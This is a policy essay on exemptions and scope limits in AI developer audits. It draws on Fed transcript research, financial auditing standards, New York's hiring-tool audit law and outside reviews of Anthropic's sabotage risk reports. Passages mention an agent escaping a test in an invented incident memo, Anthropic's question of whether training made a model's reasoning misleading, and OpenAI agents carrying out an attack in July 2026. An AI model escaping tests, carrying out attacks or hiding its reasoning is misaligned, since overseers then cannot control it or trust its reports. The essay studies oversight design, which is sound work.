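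Even a fair reading of an exemption offers limited protection when the exempt subject is vague. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold material "related solely to" their internal personnel rules and practices. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy relied on this exemption to withhold maps and data about explosions at a weapons base, arguing that they helped its staff store explosives safely. The court ruled against the Navy because explosives data are not personnel rules. "Strategy" is a much vaguer subject than "personnel", so a judge would have less reason to reject a company's description of a safety decision as strategy.

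Section 714(b) doesn't specify who decides whether something is monetary policy, and in the TALF audit the Fed's view largely settled the question. Under the Freedom of Information Act, by contrast, an agency that withholds a record must justify this to a judge, who decides the question afresh and can read the record in private. If an AI audit law didn't specify who decides what is exempt, the developer would make the first decision, because it holds the files.

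If a law exempts whole records, one paragraph about a competitor could keep ten pages of test results out of an audit. The Freedom of Information Act instead requires agencies to release any "reasonably segregable" part of a record after removing what is exempt. In *Mead Data Central* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency may withhold the rest only if it is "inextricably intertwined" with the exempt material. Section 714(b) imposes no such general duty, but its fourth clause exempts only "a part of" a discussion or communication, which suggests that GAO may see the rest.

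### Five invented records

The following example applies these points to an imaginary developer that is large enough for the Illinois audit and both federal examinations. Its frontier AI framework promises a biological-risk test before each release but sets no minimum length. It also promises a safety review before the company uses a model "extensively" inside the company, which is the word that the Illinois General Assembly used. All the records are invented:

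- **Launch minutes.** A committee cuts the biological-risk test from four weeks to five days so that the model can come out on the same day as a rival's.
- **Internal-use memo.** A manager concludes that 30 engineers writing code with an unreleased model does not count as "extensive" use, so the company can skip the safety review.
- **Agency messages.** Engineers discuss a version of the model that a federal agency will lawfully use for cyber operations. One of them worries that thieves could copy it.
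- **Incident memo.** The company's lawyer advises whether an agent's escape from a test is an incident that the company must report to the state.
- **Tone-change file.** The company retrains its model to sound less opinionated about politics. An attached test finds that it now refuses 82% of dangerous biology requests, down from 97%.

The hypothetical exemption reads: "An audit may not include deliberations on commercial strategy and related communications." The table shows what an auditor could probably demand under each text as it stands, and what adding this clause would change.

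| Invented record | Illinois, Section 10(d) | FRONTIER Act, Section 4(c) | FRONTIER Act, Section 5 | With the hypothetical clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch minutes | In scope | In scope | In scope | Probably exempt |
| Internal-use memo | In scope; **unclear** what "extensively" means | In scope; **unclear** for the same reason | In scope | **Unclear** |
| Agency messages | Theft risk in scope; the rest **unclear** | Theft risk in scope; the rest **unclear** | Theft risk in scope; the rest **unclear** | Contract talks probably exempt; the rest **unclear** |
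| Incident memo | Subject in scope; memo probably privileged | Subject in scope; memo probably privileged | As in Section 4(c), but the report must disclose a material refusal | Little or no change |
| Tone-change file | Refusals in scope | Refusals in scope; **unclear** whether the change needs a new public report | Refusals in scope | Probably exempt, including the test |

The launch minutes are in scope everywhere because a framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model, and an auditor needs the minutes to check that the review took place. Neither compliance auditor could call the five-day test a deviation, because the framework doesn't say how long a test must last. An IVO, the licensed assessor under Section 5, could still criticise the decision as inadequate.

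If the hypothetical clause applied, the developer would say that the committee was discussing how to compete. The auditor could answer that the committee was deliberating on testing, with a commercial motive. That is a reasonable reading of the word "on", but the discussion would probably still be exempt under "related communications". The auditor would still learn from the logs that the test lasted five days, but the clause would hide that the committee had planned four weeks, who wanted the change, and why.

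The hypothetical clause would also conflict with another part of the Illinois act. If the framework had required four weeks, the auditor would have to explain the deviation "and its rationale", but couldn't read the discussion in which people gave their reasons. The report might just repeat the company's explanation.

The internal-use memo is clearly relevant because the auditor has to judge whether the company was right to skip a review. But "extensively" is undefined, so it is unclear whether use by 30 engineers qualifies. The U.S. House of Representatives bill omits the word, but a compliance auditor under Section 4(c) would still apply the published framework, which in this example contains it. An IVO could look beyond the framework's wording, because Section 5 covers risks from internal use whatever the framework calls them.

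A single sentence might determine whether the hypothetical clause exempted this memo. If the manager added that a review would delay a coding product the company hopes to sell, a lawyer could describe the memo as a communication related to commercial strategy, a claim that would otherwise be weak.

The exclusion for lawful federal activity does not cover all the agency messages. A thief who copied the model would not be engaged in such activity, so the engineer's warning stays in scope. It is uncertain whether the auditor can also read about the safeguards the company removed at the agency's request. One provision of the federal bill supports giving the auditor access. It lets a developer delay its public report on a confidential deployment for national security reasons if it sends the report to the government. The drafters therefore expected the bill to cover such deployments, and they included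 no similar delay for audits.

The hypothetical clause would also give the developer a commercial argument, because supplying an agency is a sale. Messages about winning the contract would probably be exempt, and the developer might claim that the warning about theft was related to those messages. If the messages were classified, secrecy law would restrict the auditor whatever the audit statute allowed.

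For the incident memo, legal privilege matters more than the hypothetical clause. The lawyer might have to decide whether the escape injured anyone, because the Illinois duty to report a loss of control depends on that. Frameworks must cover how a company identifies incidents, so the auditor can ask what the agent did, when staff noticed and who decided not to report it. But the developer can probably withhold the lawyer's advice.

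The tone-change file is the hardest of the five to classify because one round of training affected both the model's politeness about elections, a commercial matter unrelated to catastrophic risk, and its refusals, which are a safeguard against that risk. The federal bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Retraining a model may not change how the company deploys it, and a team that thought only about tone might never ask whether an assessment was needed.

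An IVO has a better chance of catching this. If it finds that a material change has invalidated an earlier favourable assessment, it must send a supplementary report within seven days. But under the hypothetical clause, the company could classify the whole file as product positioning and withhold the attached test. A federal auditor with access to the company's systems could repeat the test and find the drop in refusals, but an Illinois auditor, who is entitled only to "materials", might not be able to.

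### Three ways to redraft the clause

Each redraft below changes one feature of the hypothetical clause.

- **Narrower noun:** "An audit may not include sales forecasts or proposed prices."
- **Risk exception:** the original clause, followed by "This does not apply to a deliberation or communication that bears on catastrophic risk."
- **Mandatory separation:** the original clause, followed by "If a record also contains other matter, the developer must give the auditor that matter and mark each removal."

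| Invented record | Narrower noun | Risk exception | Mandatory separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch minutes | Recovered, apart from any forecast or price | Recovered in full | The shorter test recovered; the reason probably lost |
| Internal-use memo | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered, apart from product plans |
| Agency messages | Recovered apart from prices, but the federal exclusion still applies | Theft warning recovered; the rest **unclear** | Theft warning recovered; the rest **unclear** |
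| Incident memo | No change | No change | No change |
| Tone-change file | Recovered | Recovered in full | Test results recovered; reasons for the new tone lost |

The redraft with the narrower noun is the easiest to apply. An auditor and a developer can usually agree on what a sales forecast is, and a written instruction to stop a pathogen test is not one, even if it is in the same folder. But forecasts sometimes explain decisions. If the committee had read an estimate that a three-week delay would cost $200 million, the auditor would see the cut but not the estimate. The redraft would also cause trouble under Section 5 of the federal bill, where an IVO may need the company's forecasts to weigh benefits against risks.

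The risk exception restores more of the information an auditor needs to understand a decision, including the complete launch minutes with their reference to the rival. The phrase "bears on" also helps the auditor, because the dictionary definition of "relating to" that the Supreme Court quoted in *Morales* includes having a "bearing" on something. The developer would find it hard to argue that cutting a biological-risk test had no bearing on catastrophic risk.

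However, the exception doesn't cover anything that the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. Illinois's definition excludes most cyberattacks that people direct. If a committee weakened a model's refusals to write malware for such attacks in order to please customers, its discussion might not bear on catastrophic risk, and so might remain exempt. Messages that concern only an agency's lawful use of a model would remain exempt for the same reason. Someone also has to decide which records bear on risk before the auditor sees them, and a developer that overlooked a danger would honestly leave the relevant record out.

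Mandatory separation works well if the commercial and safety material are in different places. In the tone-change file, the developer could remove two pages about customer complaints and hand over the test. But suppose the launch minutes include the sentence "We will stop the test after five days to match the rival's launch." After separation, it might read "We will stop the test after five days." The auditor would see the decision but not the pressure behind it, and may assume that the scientists had finished early. Because the removal is marked, the auditor at least knows to ask about it.

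A legislature that wanted some exemption could combine the last two redrafts. It would first return to the audit any record that bears on catastrophic risk, with the reasons intact, and then require the developer to separate the remainder. It could also open exempt records for a listed question, as Congress did for the Fed in 2010. For example, an auditor could read commercial deliberations solely to establish whether they led to a shorter safety test, a weaker safeguard or wider access to a model, and not to judge whether the launch was a good idea. Giving the auditor the lawyer's memo would still require a separate rule that lets the developer share it without losing privilege.

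Illinois already limits its auditor to materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, and a price list seldom is. An exemption that covered only documents like price lists would therefore be safe, but it would give the developer very little. A developer that pressed for a broader one would presumably want to withhold something that an auditor could otherwise show to be necessary.

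## Whether outside examination makes internal discussion less frank

The argument that exemptions protect frankness depends on how much people hold back when outsiders can read what they write. The laws and rulings that protect frank discussion don't measure this. The best natural experiment comes from the Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that the public might soon read what its members had said in private.

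### The forgotten transcripts

The Fed's staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but first typed a nearly word-for-word transcript and kept a copy. Most members learned of this in October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

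Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned Congress that the Fed's policymakers could not test half-formed ideas if the public would soon read them. He feared the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Members did not choose the timing of the change, and researchers can read what they said before and after it. If members care what outsiders think of their ability, economic theory predicts that they will prepare more, because outsiders will be able to see who did the work. It also predicts that those who are unsure of their ability will conform more, because they won't want to be the only one who was wrong.

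### Dissent before and after

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested the prediction about conformity with a record of the opinions that members voiced in meetings, and found that members became less willing to dissent. Their earlier working paper with the same title (2004) had reported this effect for both the interest rate and the "bias", the committee's signal about which way the rate might move next.

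In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) used Meade's data to count disagreements with Greenspan's interest-rate proposals. Their table covers voting members and leaves out 1993.

| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Opinions and votes | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken disagreements | 48 | 27 |
| Spoken disagreements by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Votes against the proposal | 35 | 13 |
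| Votes against by governors | 16 | 2 |

Spoken disagreement fell from 14.8% of opinions to 8.4%. These figures aren't adjusted for other factors, so something other than publication could explain part of the fall. Swank and colleagues found little sign of the most obvious alternative, that the committee faced easier decisions after 1993. The committee changed its main rate ten times in the later period, compared with five in the earlier one, and the Clinton administration disliked some of the increases.

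Votes against the proposal fell by 63%, while spoken disagreements fell by 44%. The larger fall in votes is harder to explain, because the committee already published its members' votes before 1993, so the release of transcripts should have affected votes less than speech. Members who no longer argued against a proposal may also have felt less able to vote against it. Or Greenspan may have faced less opposition by then, in which case the counts overstate the effect of publication.

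Regional bank presidents attend and speak at every meeting, but most of them vote only in some years. Over the whole period from 1989 to 1997, Meade (2005) recorded disagreement about the interest rate in 19.3% of non-voters' opinions and 11.8% of voters'. Members may speak more freely when they don't have to vote publicly afterwards. But all the governors vote, and they disagreed with Greenspan less often than the presidents did, so the gap may only reflect the governors' presence among the voters.

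### More preparation and fewer questions

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both effects in the transcripts. They followed the 19 members serving when the news broke, for about four years before and four years after. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used software to group words that tend to occur together into topics.

They also analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. Members first described the state of the economy, usually from material prepared over several weeks. Later, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, which left more room for spontaneous argument. The table shows how an average member's contribution changed after October 1993.

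| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% (weak evidence) | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −15.7% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29.4% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53.2% | +44.6% |

Members seem to have argued less with each other and given longer, more technical speeches. However, the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, and removing short interruptions would also have reduced the count of statements and questions. Changes in the economy over those eight years may also have affected the discussions.

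To deal with these problems, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones. Newcomers have more to prove, so publication should affect them more, while editing and economic news should affect everyone at a meeting in roughly the same way. They estimated:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \eta E_{it} + \phi\,(T_t \times E_{it}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is a measure of how member $i$ spoke at meeting $t$, such as the count of numbers mentioned. $E_{it}$ is the member's years of experience at the Fed, and $T_t$ is 1 after October 1993 and 0 before. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for each member's usual style, and $\delta_t$ accounts for anything that affected the whole meeting. The coefficient $\eta$ is the ordinary effect of experience, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation. The main coefficient, $\phi$, measures how the effect of one year's experience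 changed once members expected publication.

For numbers mentioned in the economic discussion, $\phi$ was about −0.21. A newcomer's count therefore rose by $20 \times 0.21 = 4.2$ more than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. This difference is about half the earlier average of 8.3 per meeting. Newcomers also spent more time on economic data and raised a wider range of topics than before.

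Newer members prepared more, but in the policy discussion they became more cautious and conformed more. A newcomer's statements fell further than that experienced colleague's, by an extra 34% of the earlier average, and questions fell by an extra 52%. The estimated probability of going along with Greenspan rose by about three percentage points more for the newcomer.

Hansen and colleagues then asked which effect mattered more. They measured whether the topics a member raised predicted what others discussed later, reasoning that people take up informative remarks. Newcomers became more influential after 1993 on most versions of this measure. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4% relative to veterans, depending on the version. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. But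 influential remarks can still be wrong, and they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

The evidence for each effect has weaknesses. The software's estimate of dissent showed no clear change for the average member, only a difference between newcomers and veterans. That difference was not statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40, or when they used Meade and Stasavage's record of who disagreed instead of the software's estimate.

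To check the method, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, when nothing relevant happened. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion still appeared to rise by 47.5%, almost as much as after the real change, although the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The evidence that newcomers asked fewer questions is somewhat stronger, because the false date produced a drop less than half as large as the real one did.

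The drop in questions is probably the most worrying result for a safety committee. A junior member who asks why a pathogen test will last five days may expose a bad reason without accusing anyone. If junior members ask far fewer questions, the committee could approve the change without anyone having to explain it.

### Talk that moves out of the meeting

Greenspan also predicted that members would settle their positions in private conversations and use the meeting to announce them. Swank and colleagues built a model of why this might happen. In their model, competent experts always judge the situation correctly and incompetent ones do no better than chance. Two competent experts therefore never disagree, so an open disagreement makes both look less competent.

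Suppose that each of two committee members has a 50% chance of being competent. An outsider who sees them agree would raise that estimate to 60% for each member, and one who sees them disagree would lower it to 33%. Both members therefore have a reason to meet beforehand and hide any disagreement. If the whole committee attends that earlier meeting, publication changes very little. If some members are left out, the others may decide with less information than they would have had in a single secret meeting.

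The Fed's governors had the best opportunity to do this, because they work in the same buildings as the chairman. Their spoken disagreements fell by 71% after 1993, while those of the voting bank presidents fell by 29%, from 31 to 22. The Cato Institute cites later research that also found a stronger shift towards conformity among governors.

Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan visited the governors before meetings to explain which policy he favoured. Greenspan later did this at a board meeting the day before each committee meeting. Meyer described the board meeting as a more genuine exchange than the committee's prepared presentations. The bank presidents did not take part. But Meyer arrived after the 1993 change, so his account can't establish whether such conversations were rarer before it.

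However, members don't seem to have moved their discussions to the telephone, since the committee held 27 conference calls in the part of the study period before November 1993 and only eight afterwards. When Hansen and colleagues dropped every governor except Greenspan from the analysis, their main results became stronger, so private talks between Greenspan and the governors can't account for the change in how newcomers spoke.

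The bad case in the model could easily occur at an AI developer. If the managers who want an early launch agree over lunch on a five-day test, without the two committee members who want four weeks of testing, those two lose their best chance to change the plan. An auditor might later read the minutes of a formal meeting held after the decision had been made.

### Why an audit may have a different effect

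The Fed publishes its transcripts after five years, with the speakers' names. An auditor would normally read a developer's records in confidence and could leave names out of the published report. Outsiders would then learn nothing about any one person's ability, so the pressure to conform should be weaker. People might also do less of the extra preparation, because both effects come from wanting to look competent.

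But engineers have worries that central bankers don't. A Fed governor's full term lasts 14 years, while a company can usually dismiss an engineer much sooner. An auditor might read an engineer's message within a year, and the executives who decide on promotions may receive the full report. A victim's lawyer could later demand the message as evidence. Even an audit with few readers could therefore make engineers more cautious than delayed publication made Fed officials, especially if the audit named individuals. However, staff already know that managers and company lawyers can read their messages, so an auditor may not change their habits much.

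Fed staff recorded the whole meeting, so members could choose their words but couldn't keep anything they said out of the record. A company's safety committee could instead argue as frankly as before and write down only the result. The Fed transcripts can't show how common this would be, because members didn't have that option.

The change at the Fed also did not test the effect of a confidential auditor, because Congress's auditors are still not allowed to examine the deliberations that the public can read five years later.

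Hansen and colleagues suggest separating open debate from prepared positions, as the Bank of England has done. Its committee debates freely on one day and reads out prepared statements on the next. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day eight years later, but not of the first day. An AI developer could let its safety committee argue without a transcript and then have each member write down a position for the auditor.

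That arrangement would encourage people to think through their reasons, but it is less suitable for an audit meant to detect pressure. If a manager talked both objectors out of their objections during the unrecorded debate, neither written position would mention a longer test. To see that the original plan was for four weeks, the auditor would need at least the papers that members had before the debate.

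### Reports from pilots and hospital staff

Pilots who report mistakes and hospitals that analyse errors are a closer comparison for an AI developer's staff than central bankers are. Lawmakers protected these reports because they believed people would otherwise stay silent. To test that belief, researchers would have to measure how the laws changed reporting, and a count of reports is not enough.

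Suppose pilots make 1,000 mistakes a year and report 100 of them. The government then protects pilots who report mistakes from punishment, and the number of reports doubles to 200. Pilots may have become twice as willing to report, or they may have made twice as many mistakes because traffic grew. To tell which happened, researchers need a record of mistakes that doesn't depend on the pilots, such as radar data showing aircraft at the wrong altitude. In hospitals, they could compare reports of mistakes with a sample of patients' charts.

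Even a large increase would only partly support an exemption from audit, because outsiders at NASA and the patient safety organisations already read these reports. It would better support limits on punishment and on naming people.

### What a study of AI developers would need to measure

A study of frankness at an AI developer would need to look beyond recorded objections. Fewer objections might mean that staff had become afraid to write them, but also that the company was making better decisions or that people had started objecting by phone. Longer minutes would be equally ambiguous, since the Fed's members spoke more words while asking fewer questions. Researchers would want at least these measures:

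- **Recorded disagreement:** the share of safety decisions with a written objection, and the number of questions that junior staff ask.
- **Hidden disagreement:** anonymous answers, soon after a meeting, to a question such as "Did you have a concern that you didn't raise?"
- **Preparation:** whether committee members opened the test results before the meeting, and how long before.
- **Movement off the record:** the number of calls and informal meetings shortly before a decision, and the use of messages that delete themselves.
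- **Missed warnings:** when a problem emerges later, whether anyone knew about it and whether they told the committee.

Old company messages could provide a baseline, much as the forgotten transcripts did. But simply comparing messages from before and after an audit begins could mislead. Anthropic, for example, invited embedded evaluators soon after its models broke into other organisations' systems. If its staff now raise more concerns, the reason may be the incidents rather than the evaluators.

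Comparing companies in Illinois would be difficult because the state's audits apply to perhaps a dozen of them, and most will start at about the same time. A better design would compare teams inside one company. Researchers could randomly assign some teams to an auditor who never repeats names and others to an auditor who names people in the board's copy of the report. Every team would still be audited, so the company wouldn't have to break the law. This experiment would test the effect of naming people. To estimate the effect of the audit itself, the company would need an earlier baseline or some unaudited teams.

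Such a study would need about 400 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in written objections as big as the fall in spoken disagreement at the Fed, from 14.8% to 8.4%. That assumes the decisions are independent. Because the same few people would make many of them, the true number would be higher, and researchers might have to combine data from several companies or years.

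Staff could also become more careful about what they write if the researchers, who are outsiders too, read their messages. The researchers could reduce this problem by using software to count objections and questions instead of reading the messages themselves, and by asking the auditor, who can already read the messages, to check a sample of the counts.

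## Who decides what is out of scope, and what past reviews show

A developer may refuse to show an auditor staff messages about a shortened pathogen test because it thinks staff will be less frank if outsiders can read what they write. The developer, the auditor, a regulator or a court must then decide whether the auditor needs the messages, and how much the public learns about the dispute depends on who decides.

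### Four possible deciders

The developer decides what is out of scope by default, because it holds the files. An auditor who disagrees can look for other evidence, resign, or complain in the audit report. In a voluntary review, even that complaint may need the developer's approval.

For example, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to make it dangerous. OpenAI accepted only testing recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model. When METR asked which results would make OpenAI classify a model as "High" risk, OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them. OpenAI also had METR delete a reference to differences between a draft paper and the published version, because it considered drafts confidential. Readers know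 about the deletion only because METR mentioned it in a footnote.

If the law let the auditor decide what is in scope, the developer would have to hand over the requested messages or break the law. The auditor knows best which evidence is missing, but may ask for too little if it wants the company to hire it again. The Illinois act's phrase "reasonably necessary" leaves unclear who decides what is necessary. The public would hear about a developer's refusal only if the auditor reported it.

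A regulator could rule within days, treat every company alike and fine those that disobeyed. The proposed FRONTIER Act would give an official a similar role in disputes over redactions. But a regulator may keep its rulings secret, as bank examiners mostly do, and the public would then learn very little.

A judge is the best person to settle a claim of legal privilege and can read the disputed messages in private. The judgment and its reasons are normally public, even if the messages stay sealed. But a lawsuit could easily outlast a yearly audit. Only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois act, so an auditor would have to either persuade that office to sue or rely on the auditor's own contract with the developer.

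### When a financial auditor cannot see enough

Financial auditors can't force a company to open its files either, but they control the opinion they sign. International Standard on Auditing 705 and similar American standards set out what to do if a scope limitation leaves auditors without enough evidence.

Suppose a retailer with $500 million in assets won't let its auditor into a warehouse that supposedly holds $40 million of stock. The auditor asks the managers to reconsider, tells the board, and looks for other evidence, such as delivery records. If that isn't enough, the auditor judges how much the missing evidence could matter. An error of up to $40 million is material, but it wouldn't make the rest of the accounts unreliable. Under the international standard, the auditor would give a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the problem.

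If the retailer instead withheld the sales records of most of its shops, the possible errors would affect the accounts as a whole. The auditor would have to resign or issue a disclaimer, which means giving no opinion. The American standard for listed companies is stricter when the client itself imposes the restriction. If the restriction is significant, the auditor should ordinarily issue a disclaimer, so the retailer might not get even a qualified opinion for the locked warehouse.

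These opinions matter because other people act on them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor qualified their opinion because the audit's scope was limited, so the retailer has a strong reason to let the auditor into the warehouse. An AI developer in Illinois would face no automatic penalty for a qualified audit, though the attorney general might read it and investigate.

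### How a qualified AI audit might read

Suppose a developer's framework requires its release committee to consider every written safety objection, and the developer won't show the auditor the committee's minutes. An invented report that followed the financial rule might include this:

> In the auditor's qualified conclusion, the developer substantially complied with its published framework during 2028, except for the possible effects of the matter described below. The framework requires the release committee to consider every written safety objection before it approves a model. For the May release, the developer supplied the test plan, test logs and signed approval, but withheld the committee's minutes and messages, which it described as commercial strategy. The auditor interviewed the chair but found no other evidence of whether anyone had objected or how the committee had responded.

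A reader would learn which promise the auditor couldn't check and why. If the developer had withheld the records of every release that year, the auditor probably couldn't judge most of the framework and should decline to give an opinion.

But if the framework didn't mention objections, the auditor might not report the refusal at all. A statutory exemption for commercial strategy could have the same effect if the auditor treated the minutes as outside its task. Lawmakers who wanted an exemption could reduce this problem by requiring each report to list the records the developer withheld under that exemption.

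The Digital Services Act, under which some auditors have issued disclaimers, comes closest to the financial rule. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act bill would require the assessor to report material limits, but not to give a weaker verdict because of them. The bill's annual audit and the Illinois audit have no express equivalent. American accountants have a similar rule for examining things other than accounts. The Illinois act's reference to generally accepted auditing standards might make that rule apply, though an auditor from another profession might argue that it doesn't.

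### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows the risk of letting companies decide whether an audit law applies to them. The city passed it in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. According to *Pramana* (2026), a paper on checking the claims of AI agents, an employer that uses an automated tool to make employment decisions must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates ten business days in advance.

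The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The main result is an impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or why an employer kept using a tool after a poor result.

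It can also miss bias in the categories it does cover. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that the city's guidance lets a tool's vendor pool data from several employers, and that the sample calculation appears to merge different positions. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, but 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for office jobs. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.6 for the disadvantaged sex. In the merged data, the tool selects 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1.0.

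Auditors also have a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

But the employer first decides whether it needs an audit. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's decision. Under the city's rule, a tool's score substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the score at 33%, an interview at 34% and references at 33% could conclude that it needs no audit. A rejected applicant usually can't see those weights.

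Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to applicants from 13, or 3.3%. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided their tool was outside the definition, and the researchers couldn't tell which. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided the law didn't apply to them.

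The city's enforcement agency did not solve this problem. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt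 most of the audit's recommendations.

A large AI developer would find it harder to claim that the Illinois act doesn't apply to it, because the act sets numerical thresholds for revenue and computing power. It would have more freedom to interpret undefined terms such as "extensively". New York's experience suggests that developers should have to write a dated explanation whenever they decide that a duty doesn't apply, so that the auditor has a record to check.

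### Outside reviews at Anthropic

Developers have invited outsiders to do deeper reviews than the New York audits. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the reasoning.

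METR received the full report, the unredacted draft of the internal review, sample test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about whether training could have made the model's written reasoning misleading.

Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR didn't accuse anyone of hiding this. A reviewer who had only the first written answer would have relied on a mistake.

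METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers to the list with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. METR could not publish the answers or directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing it had used for training.

Anthropic chose what to remove from the public report, citing misuse and commercial sensitivity. It mainly removed details of how it trains models and filters data. METR read the removed passages and judged the redactions reasonable on balance. Exempting these subjects from the review would have hidden the commercially sensitive material from METR as well as the public.

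METR learned less from the review about how managers reached their decisions. It saw evidence behind a threshold decision and asked whether anyone had reported a breach of the safety policy. Anthropic said it had received no such reports about sabotage risks. But the materials METR listed include no committee minutes or messages between executives, so METR could easily have missed an overruled objection.

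In February 2026, Anthropic made regular Risk Reports part of its safety policy. In its launch announcement, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, the company promised to give outside reviewers "unredacted or minimally-redacted access" and to have its reasoning and decision-making publicly reviewed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is worded more cautiously, describing outside review of Risk Reports as an aim and listing it among the company's planned measures for models that could automate AI research.

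Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says that since April the trust has been able to request an outside review and approve the company's choice of reviewers. This is a better safeguard than letting the managers choose alone, but the trust had not requested a review by the time The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the new reports but says they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

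METR did several reviews in 2026. In March, it reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), it read five passages that the public version left out, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Later reviews covered single sections of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In May, METR published an original and an updated review of the section on automated research, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report (METR, 2026). In October and November, it reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research. A favourable review of one section doesn't cover the rest of the report or decisions the company left out of it.

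### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the attack that its agents carried out in July 2026. They published a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

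The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. After they raised questions about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. The number of agent transcripts they could study grew from about 285 to about 1,300. They also received the agents' messages to each other and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. METR thinks a thorough investigation needs more access. The Decoder reports that METR would want to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents.

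OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies. At least one important management decision fell within the agreed dates but outside the questions. OpenAI had paused a number of evaluations after a security problem in early July, and it approved a restart on 7 July, days before the attack. The report gives the date of the approval, but none of the seven questions covered who gave it, what they knew or whether anyone objected. The choice of questions kept the discussion of the restart out of the investigation as effectively as a subject exemption could have.

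OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the joint report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to the company had more than 100. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it.

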